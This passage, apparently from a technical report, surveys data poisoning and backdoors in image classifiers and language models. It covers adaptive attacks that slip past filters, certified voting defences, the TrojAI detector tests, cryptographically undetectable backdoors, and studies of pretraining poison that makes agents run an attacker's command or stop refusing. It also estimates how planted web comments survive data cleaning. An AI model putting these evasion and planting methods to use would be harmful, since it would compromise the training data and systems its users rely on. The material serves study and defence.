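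Activation clustering, for example, depends on poisoned images forming a separate group. An attacker can make this group harder to separate by adding the sticker to more stop signs and leaving their labels correct. The network can then no longer classify by the sticker alone, so the features of poisoned and clean images become more alike. This may weaken the backdoor, but the attacker will accept that if the filter misses most of the poison. The Adap-Patch attack from the previous section uses this method.

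To test a defence against adaptive attacks, the tester needs full access to its code and settings, and has to design an attack that violates an assumption the defence relies on. The attack should first succeed against an undefended model, because otherwise its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works. The tester then reports the defence's worst result at each poison budget, since an attacker would choose the attack that works best.

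Even a failed adaptive attack is only moderate evidence that a defence works, because a more skilful attacker might have succeeded. The inventors of a defence also have little incentive to break it, so it is better for somebody else to design the attack.

### A guarantee by majority vote

A certified defence avoids this problem, because its guarantee covers every possible attack up to a stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give such a guarantee by training many models on separate parts of the data. The method has four steps:

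1. Calculate a number from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values.
2. Use this number to assign the example to one of k groups.
3. Train one model on each group.
4. Let all k models classify a new input, and choose the class with the most votes.

An inserted example goes into only one group, so it can change only one model and one vote. For this to hold, an example's group must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to groups in rotation, one new example near the beginning would move all the later ones to different groups. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each group and fix the random seeds.

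Suppose 151 models vote for "stop" and 60 for "speed limit", the runner-up. The worst thing one inserted image can do is to move a vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 45 insertions, "stop" still wins by at least 106 to 105. With 46, "speed limit" could win by 106 to 105. In general, the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the answer is

ρ = ⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

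where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The term t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In this example, ρ is 45 either way.

Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image may be assigned to a different group. The guarantee here therefore covers only 22 altered images. Choosing images that will go to particular groups doesn't help an attacker, because the calculation already assumes that every poisoned image corrupts a different model.

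According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without poison. For example, it doesn't cover a sticker that works as an evasion attack on clean models.

This method reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small fraction of the data. In the table below, the guaranteed number is the largest number of insertions or deletions at which at least half the test images are still certain to be classified correctly.

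| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With k groups, the guarantee cannot exceed k/2, so a large guarantee requires many groups. But the models get worse as the groups get smaller, and on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, adding groups reduced both the accuracy and the guarantee.

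On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee covers 9 images out of 50,000. The vote reached 70.16% accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-18 in BackdoorBench reached 93.65%. Levine and Feizi used a different network, so splitting the data may not explain the whole gap. Few developers would give up more than 20 points of accuracy for protection against 9 images, when the backdoors in the previous section used 150 or more.

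The trade-off is much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn features from all the images, without their labels, and only the labels need to be split into groups. With 1,000 groups, Levine and Feizi reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a guarantee against 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later got somewhat stronger guarantees from the general method by using each example to train several models. There may not be much room for further progress of this kind. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting over separate groups is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible.

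### How TrojAI tested detectors

The buyer of a model often has no access to its training data but needs to know whether the model contains a backdoor. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI to develop detectors for this situation. Work began in 2020, and the last test rounds were in late 2024. Research teams built the detectors, and NIST made most of the models and ran the tests.

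NIST made 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors, which TrojAI calls trojans. The smallest were simple networks with a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the early rounds, NIST pasted artificial traffic signs onto street scenes, added triggers such as coloured polygons, changed the labels and trained image classifiers on the result. Later triggers included photo filters and phrases, and some models had as many as four. NIST made an early batch of 200 classifiers only to try out the equipment, and warns researchers in *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset* not to use it.

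A detector can confuse a backdoor with an ordinary mistake. If a model often misreads a certain sign, poor training may be the cause, and a patch that fools it may be an evasion attack that also works on clean models. NIST therefore tried to make all the models accurate and hard to fool, and rejected those that missed its targets. The rejected and surplus models totalled 28,235, more than NIST used in the tests.

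Detection also depends on whether models are trained from scratch or fine-tuned. When NIST trained models from scratch, each began with different random parameters, so even two clean models had very different weights. When it fine-tuned copies of one public model, the weights stayed close to the original, which made detection easier for methods that look for unusual differences in the weights. NIST preferred training from scratch for this reason, but it had to fine-tune the language models because of the cost.

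For most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set with the correct answers so teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set secret and ran the teams' software on it in virtual machines without a network connection. The teams saw only their scores and could not inspect the test models by hand.

The teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, however, and keep whatever changes raised their score. After enough attempts, a detector can fit the peculiarities of a test set even if the set is secret. NIST checked for this with the third set, the holdout. The teams never received regular scores on the holdout, so a detector that did well on the test set and badly on the holdout had probably adapted to the test set.

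TrojAI's arrangement was good at preventing cheating, but it did not fully test detectors against adaptive attacks. The teams adjusted their detectors to the models, but NIST finished each round's models beforehand and didn't tailor the backdoors to the submitted detectors. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could modify a model's weights to evade detectors that examine them.

### The area under the ROC curve

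A TrojAI detector gave each model a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the model was poisoned. To turn scores into decisions, a user picks a threshold and flags every model that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned models but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, at each threshold, the share of poisoned models flagged against the share of clean models flagged.

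The area under the curve (AUC) is also the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one:

AUC = (pairs in which the poisoned model scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The poisoned model has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

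TrojAI first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a probability p that a model is poisoned, the penalty is −ln p when the model is poisoned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. In one round in August 2020, a detector with an AUC of 0.71 ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, nine times that of always answering 0.5. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors any better at finding backdoors. The programme eventually switched to AUC as its main measure.

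A buyer can't work out from a detector's AUC which threshold to use or how many false alarms to expect. About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, while the share among public models is unknown and probably much smaller. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models are poisoned, and a detector flags 90% of these and 10% of the clean ones. It flags 90 poisoned models and 990 clean ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct.

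### Results by round

Most of the successful detectors used one of two methods. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, searches for an input pattern that changes the model's answers. Weight analysis trains a classifier to separate poisoned models from clean ones using statistics of their parameters, such as averages and extremes.

The table gives the best AUC Reese and colleagues list for each method in their main results. A dash means they list none.

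| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | Image classification | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| March 2021 to January 2022 (five rounds) | Language tasks with small models | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| December 2022 | Malware in PDF files | – | 0.99 |
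| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Game-playing agents, varied surroundings | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | – | 0.97 |
| November 2023 | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | – |

Small differences in the table mean little. The June 2020 test set had 100 models, and if half were poisoned, an AUC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. The network-traffic results come from only 48 test models, which gives a standard error of about 0.07, but they are still clearly worse than most of the others.

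Weight analysis is usually fast because it doesn't need to run the model. In several rounds, it took about ten minutes to check all the models. But it must be trained on many examples of poisoned and clean models, and it tends to get worse as models grow, since a backdoor in a larger model can consist of many tiny changes. Trigger inversion worked better on large models and can produce the suspected trigger as evidence, but it takes much more computation and works best when the trigger is small and always the same.

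The results also depended on how the organisers made the models. In the separate Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, all models started from random parameters. A simple weight-based detector had an AUC of 0.54 on the challenge's MNIST models, barely better than guessing. Sorting the weights by size raised the AUC to 0.87, because the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary. On TrojAI's ResNet classifiers from September 2022, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because those models shared a starting point and the original order therefore carried useful information.

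Teams retuned their detectors for each round, and a detector built for image models often failed on language models until its developers largely rebuilt it. High scores in many rounds therefore don't show that any one detector would work on an unfamiliar kind of model.

False alarms were a persistent problem. Some clean models had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger. TrojAI's scoring counted flagging such a model as an error because nobody had put a backdoor in it, although the warning might still be useful to a buyer.

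People may not recognise a trigger even after it has been found. In a 2024 competition, teams tried to recover 16 triggers from one image classifier, and 100 people who were shown the results had to choose the right description from eight. For the entry that came second, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Removing backdoors proved harder than detecting them. In the TrojAI round on repairing language models, the best entry on the published leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52. NIST's sample program, which showed teams the required format, came third with 0.45.

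### Detectors for language models

The trigger for a backdoor in a language model can be any sequence of words, so a detector can't try them all. BAIT, a detector from one of the TrojAI teams, searches for the output the backdoor produces instead. If a backdoor makes the model produce one fixed sentence, the model will often assign unusually high probability to the rest of that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries different first words and flags the model if the words that follow have probabilities close to 1.

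In the developers' own tests, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five older search methods that they adapted to the task. It also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round, including a revised version that it passed on the first attempt without retuning.

The test set for that round contained only 12 models. If six were poisoned, a random ranking would put all six above the clean ones once in 924 tries on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a single entry's perfect score. But a detector that misjudges one model in 20 would have a better than even chance of getting all 12 right.

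The backdoors were also unusually strong. NIST accepted a poisoned language model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues describe a follow-up test with 12 rejected models whose triggers all worked less often than that. Four detectors had scored 1.00 in the original round, but the worst of them did little better than chance on the weaker backdoors. A weaker backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can use the trigger many times.

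The same change did far less harm in the question-answering round, where the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. It isn't clear why the rounds differed, and with so few language models, the difference may be partly due to chance.

BAIT also depends on the backdoor having a fixed answer. If the trigger makes a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training, the output varies, so there is no single sentence to find. Reese and colleagues regard backdoors in large language models as unsolved, partly because an attacker can use an abstract topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger. TrojAI's perfect scores are for much simpler backdoors than these.

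### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose computing time stays manageable as the problem gets larger.

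Their simpler construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. The attacker adds a check to an ordinary classifier that reads a message and a signature from the input, for example from the lowest binary digit of each pixel value. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the original classifier's answer otherwise.

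To use the backdoor, the attacker signs a message and writes the message and signature into the image. This changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, enough for a common type of signature that is 512 bits long.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a tester who can only query the two models could efficiently find an input on which the models disagree. The models disagree only when the input contains a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one without the secret key. If the signature scheme is secure, such a forgery is infeasible, and so is finding the backdoor by queries. Even a person who has seen some triggered images can't make one that carries a new message.

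But a tester who can read the model's code may notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that stays hidden even from someone with all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a particular type of model, random Fourier features, which in simplified form computes

f(x) = sign( w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors g₁ … gₘ at random, keeps them fixed, and uses the training data only to set the weights w₁ … wₘ. The malicious trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by a whole number of periods plus about half a period, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the model's answer.

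Telling these vectors apart from ordinary random ones without knowing s is a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe it is infeasible, because an efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades. If an efficient test could distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, anyone could solve this problem by training a model with a set of vectors in the usual way and applying the test to find out which kind they were. So if the cryptographers are right, no such test can exist.

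The assumption is unproven, like most in cryptography, but the result's narrow scope is a bigger limitation in practice. The attacker has to control the training process, not just some of the data. Someone who uploads poisoned photographs to the web can't choose the model's random vectors or add a signature check. The proof for testers with full access also covers only simple models with one layer of fixed random features, not the deep networks that developers normally train.

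The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, but it doesn't make the others harder to find. A scan can still expose a BadNets patch or a fixed planted sentence, which forces attackers to use more difficult methods. However, a buyer with good reason to distrust the trainer can't treat a clean scan as proof that the model is safe.

Such a buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. For instance, slightly changing every input's pixel values at random would destroy a signature hidden in their lowest digits, although an attacker who expected this could hide the signature in a form that survives the changes. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that removing backdoors may avoid some of the difficulties of detecting them. A buyer could also prevent the trainer from choosing the vectors by supplying the random numbers for training and repeating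 part of the run to check that the trainer used them.

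## How poisoning is tested in language models

Developers train a language model in several stages, each with its own data, and an attacker can poison the data at any stage. A tester therefore has to choose a stage as well as an attack, and decide what counts as damage, since a model that writes free text can go wrong in more ways than a classifier that picks one of ten labels.

### Where poison can enter

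In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Each token is the label for the text before it, so people don't need to label the data, and an attacker who gets a web page into the collection also controls the labels on that page.

To turn the pretrained model into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of requests and good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Many developers then train the model to favour better answers, using pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference data). Outside contractors often write fine-tuning data, and an attacker could be one of them.

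Some systems look up documents when a user asks a question and pass them to the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can plant a false document in the collection the system searches. Researchers call this poisoning too, although it isn't data poisoning in the strict sense because the model's parameters stay the same.

| Stage | What the attacker supplies | Typical damage | Typical measure |
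|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text | Nonsense after a trigger, biased answers, false facts | How improbable the output is, or which of two statements the model rates as more probable |
| Fine-tuning | Requests with answers | Lost refusals when the trigger is present | Share of harmful requests that the model answers |
| Preference data | Comparisons of answers | Hidden content or bias in answers | How often that content appears |
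| Retrieval | Documents in the collection | A false answer to a chosen question | Share of chosen questions that get the attacker's answer |

### The 250-document experiment

Early research on poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

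The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that an influential 2022 study recommended for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

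Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger keyword and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to create a "denial-of-service" backdoor, which makes the model write nonsense whenever the keyword appears. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests would have been harder to test, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text anyway.

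To detect nonsense automatically, they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) / T )

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The testers took 300 passages, let the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text had visibly deteriorated by then.

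The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. It worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

The same number of poisoned documents affected some models more than others. Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460.

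Nobody tested a number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum may be lower than 250. In the two largest models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so 150 might have been enough.

The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens. For the largest model, this gives

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

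The poisoned text made up about one token in 620,000 of the largest dataset and 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model. To poison 0.1% of the largest dataset, an attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length as those used in the test.

Anthropic describes the behaviour tested in the experiment as low-stakes and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The testers measured the models straight after pretraining, before the later training that a commercial model goes through.

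### Count and share in other experiments

Souly and colleagues checked the finding with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

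One exception occurred when many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the parameters. The model then needed more poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, perhaps because learning it takes several separate updates. An attacker's web pages would probably be spread too thinly across the training data for this to matter.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor removed refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, learned to answer harmful requests when they came with a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Another language model judged whether each answer complied. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the testers raised the total from 1,000 to 100,000. They fitted this formula to the results:

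S ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

S is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives β ≈ 30 when n is 1,000 and β ≈ 34 when n is 100,000. The attacker would therefore need about four more examples for a dataset a hundred times as large. The published coefficients are rounded, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one isn't reliable for much larger datasets.

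The developer's settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to pass 80% success. But in the smallest dataset, changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, moved the required number from 20 to 90.

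Some of the damage in these runs came from the fine-tuning itself. The original Llama model answered 95 of 100 easy science questions correctly, and one poisoned version answered 75. A model fine-tuned in the same way without poison got only 50 right, so the poisoned model's lower score was due to fine-tuning rather than poison.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general may still need to poison a certain share of its training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's general quality falls as the share of poisoned data rises.

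### Whether later training removes the poison

A backdoor from pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into chatbots with fine-tuning and preference training. The four attacks they tried were meant to make the models output nonsense, make false claims, answer requests they should refuse, or reveal the user's prompt.

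Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after all the training. The nonsense attack survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors that removed refusals mostly disappeared. They also point out that Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model size, so the larger models had less data relative to their size than usual.

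Souly and colleagues' backdoors were easier to remove. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. This brought attack success close to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to reduce it to below 30%.

However, that test favours the defender, because the new examples contradict the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write examples to correct it, and ordinary safety training may never address it.

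Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested for biased answers rather than a backdoor. They planted short texts that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They gave the models pairs of sentences that differed only in which brand they favoured, and counted how often the models gave the higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's brand.

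With 0.1% poison, this preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest. Graf and colleagues used 20 test pairs for each of three brand comparisons, so two or three points could easily be due to chance.

### A backdoor that runs a command

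*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding test so far. The model is an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for the user's computer. The backdoor makes it write a command that would download and run the attacker's program, which is far more harmful than writing nonsense.

The testers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. Each model then went through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions to computer tasks. The trigger was either a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, or a type of file path that could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers.

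Hu and colleagues had the agent answer each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contains the harmful command. The table gives the results after all training, averaged over three seeds, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

| Parameters | File path, any of 32 answers | File path, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 answers | Rare string, single answer |
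|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor succeeded in 1.8% of answers, but 10.5% of prompts produced at least one success in 32 answers. If every prompt had the same chance of success, the second figure would be 44%, so the backdoor must work fairly often on a small group of prompts and rarely or never on the rest. An attacker who can try many prompts would care about the 10.5% figure, while a user wondering about one request would care about the 1.8% figure.

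In the controls, unpoisoned models never wrote the command, and after the later training the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without a trigger. Success rates varied widely between seeds. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs.

With the rare string, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model worked 0.4% of the time right after pretraining and 13.1% of the time after fine-tuning, probably because the model first had to learn the format of a conversation. A test right after pretraining would have missed much of the danger, so testers should measure backdoors after every stage.

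Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, with one seed per setting. In all five runs with 250 documents, the harmful command never appeared after the later training. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' results, because the two studies tested different behaviours, used different documents and measured at different stages. Hu and colleagues' documents were also much shorter, with an average of about 200 tokens implied by their number and their share of the data. At that length, 250 of them contain roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 documents in the nonsense experiment.

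Increasing the number of documents to 2,500 makes the amounts of text similar, but the attack still succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts, with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string. With 50,000 documents and the same trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The amount of clean data also differed, but with one run each, chance could explain much of this uneven pattern. Nobody has yet shown that a constant number of documents is enough to make agents take harmful actions.

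### Planted text and data cleaning

Developers normally clean web text before using it, and Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would survive. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and simulated this on saved web pages without touching live sites. For a randomly chosen page, the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

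In this estimate, 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality. At these rates, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Because most of those pages have no comment section, the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The estimate is based on one public filtering system, and many sites may block automated comments.

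Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of nonsense used in the 250-document experiment but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. A poisoned page that reads like ordinary prose is therefore more likely to survive rewriting than one that relies on nonsense.

Searching the data for a known trigger may not help either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) poisoned less than 0.005% of a model's training tokens and taught it a secret response that never appeared in the training text.

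### Benchmarks for the cheaper stages

Few groups can afford to pretrain dozens of models, so most benchmarks cover the stages after pretraining. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 widely used models against two types of attack on preference data, across eight scenarios. The attacks make a model add hidden content or bias to its answers but otherwise behave normally.

The effect of model size differed between model families, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. The strength of the attack and the share of poison had a log-linear relationship, which forms a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale. Some attacks also worked with triggers absent from the poisoned data, so a tester who tries only the original trigger may underestimate how often the behaviour appears.

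*BackdoorLLM* (2024) covers seven defences and four families of attack: data poisoning, and attacks that alter the model's weights, its internal activity while it processes a request, or the reasoning it writes before an answer. According to Reese and colleagues, its results show that backdoor attacks are feasible on a range of models and that larger models may be more vulnerable to some attacks.

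*ELBA-Bench* (2025) reduces computation further by including only attacks that need no fine-tuning or that train a small part of the model's parameters. This makes comparisons practical, but a good score on such a benchmark is no evidence about poison in the pretraining data.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard sets but much worse on the expanded ones. More elaborate retrieval systems, including agents, were also vulnerable.

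Retrieval tests take little compute because they involve no training, but their results depend heavily on the set-up. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey, reports a success rate of over 90% for the PoisonedRAG attack with five planted documents per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the same attack succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions, depending on the version of the attack, the GPT model and the question set.

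The number of planted documents probably explains much of the gap. The 2025 paper reports a recall of almost 1, which means that the system found nearly every planted document, and an F1 score of 0.33. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of retrieved documents that are poisoned:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a recall of 1, an F1 of one third gives a precision of 0.2. Only one in five retrieved documents was poisoned, so the model also received unpoisoned documents it could use.

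A system can retrieve a poisoned document without the model giving the attacker's answer. In the same comparison, the system retrieved every document planted by an attack called CPA, yet the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% to 6% of questions. Testers should therefore report the share of false answers as well as the retrieval scores.

### Why nobody repeats a frontier training run

Every test of pretraining poison needs new training runs, and the compute they require rises steeply with model size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so at 20 tokens per parameter, a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute. Training a model with 1.3 trillion parameters once would take 10,000 times as much compute as training the largest model in the 250-document experiment.

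Pretraining many models takes a lot of computing time, even when the models are small. Hu and colleagues needed 16 high-end graphics processors for four and a half days to pretrain one 4-billion-parameter model. Their main results come from 36 pretraining runs across the three sizes, which took about 1,430 processor-days in total, or almost four years on a single processor.

Testers save money by training small models, resuming training from a saved copy, or poisoning only the fine-tuning data, but each method leaves something out. Resuming from a saved copy worked well for the German backdoor, but it can't show how well a behaviour planted early would survive the rest of pretraining unless testers run that training too. Fine-tuning tests can use large models, but they assume the attacker can access data that developers usually control more closely than web text.

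### Can small models predict what happens in large ones?

The best argument for extrapolating is that the number of poisoned documents required hardly changed while model size grew 22-fold. A plausible explanation is that larger models train on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but also learn more from each example, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

Other results suggest that larger models could be easier to poison. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors more easily than one with 1.5 billion. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, attack success also rose with every increase in model size.

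The evidence on model size is mixed. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models, while PoisonBench found different patterns in different model families. The results may disagree because the studies tested different behaviours. Ordinary fine-tuning data could easily weaken a general preference for one brand, but it may never contain the specific trigger that a backdoor needs. If so, a trend for one kind of poison is weak evidence about another.

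The gap to frontier models is also wide. A model with 1.3 trillion parameters is a hundred times larger than one with 13 billion, and nobody has tested a fixed number of documents across nearly that wide a range. No published study appears to have repeated the 250-document experiment above 13 billion parameters. Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The experiment went no higher than 40, and only for its two smallest models.

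Hu and colleagues note that many frontier developers now add a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality text, and that its effect on poisoning is unknown. Commercial fine-tuning is probably also longer and more varied than the fine-tuning in these studies, so it could remove more backdoors.

Experiments on small models are good evidence that an attack is possible and a reasonable way to compare defences. They also justify planning for an attacker who can plant a few hundred documents instead of one who controls 0.1% of the web. But a frontier model might take more or fewer than 250 documents to compromise, because the number may depend on the target behaviour, document length and later training as well as model size.

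A developer could test the extrapolation to larger models directly at moderate cost. It would train poisoned models at four or five sizes with several seeds each, fine-tune them all with its real process, and record a prediction for the next size before training it. If the prediction failed at 30 billion parameters, there would be little reason to trust extrapolating to a trillion.

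## How red teams use a test environment

A benchmark runs attacks chosen in advance, whereas a red team can change its attack after seeing how the system reacts. For example, if activation clustering removed the team's poisoned road signs from the training data, the team could switch to Adap-Patch or another attack designed to get past such filters.

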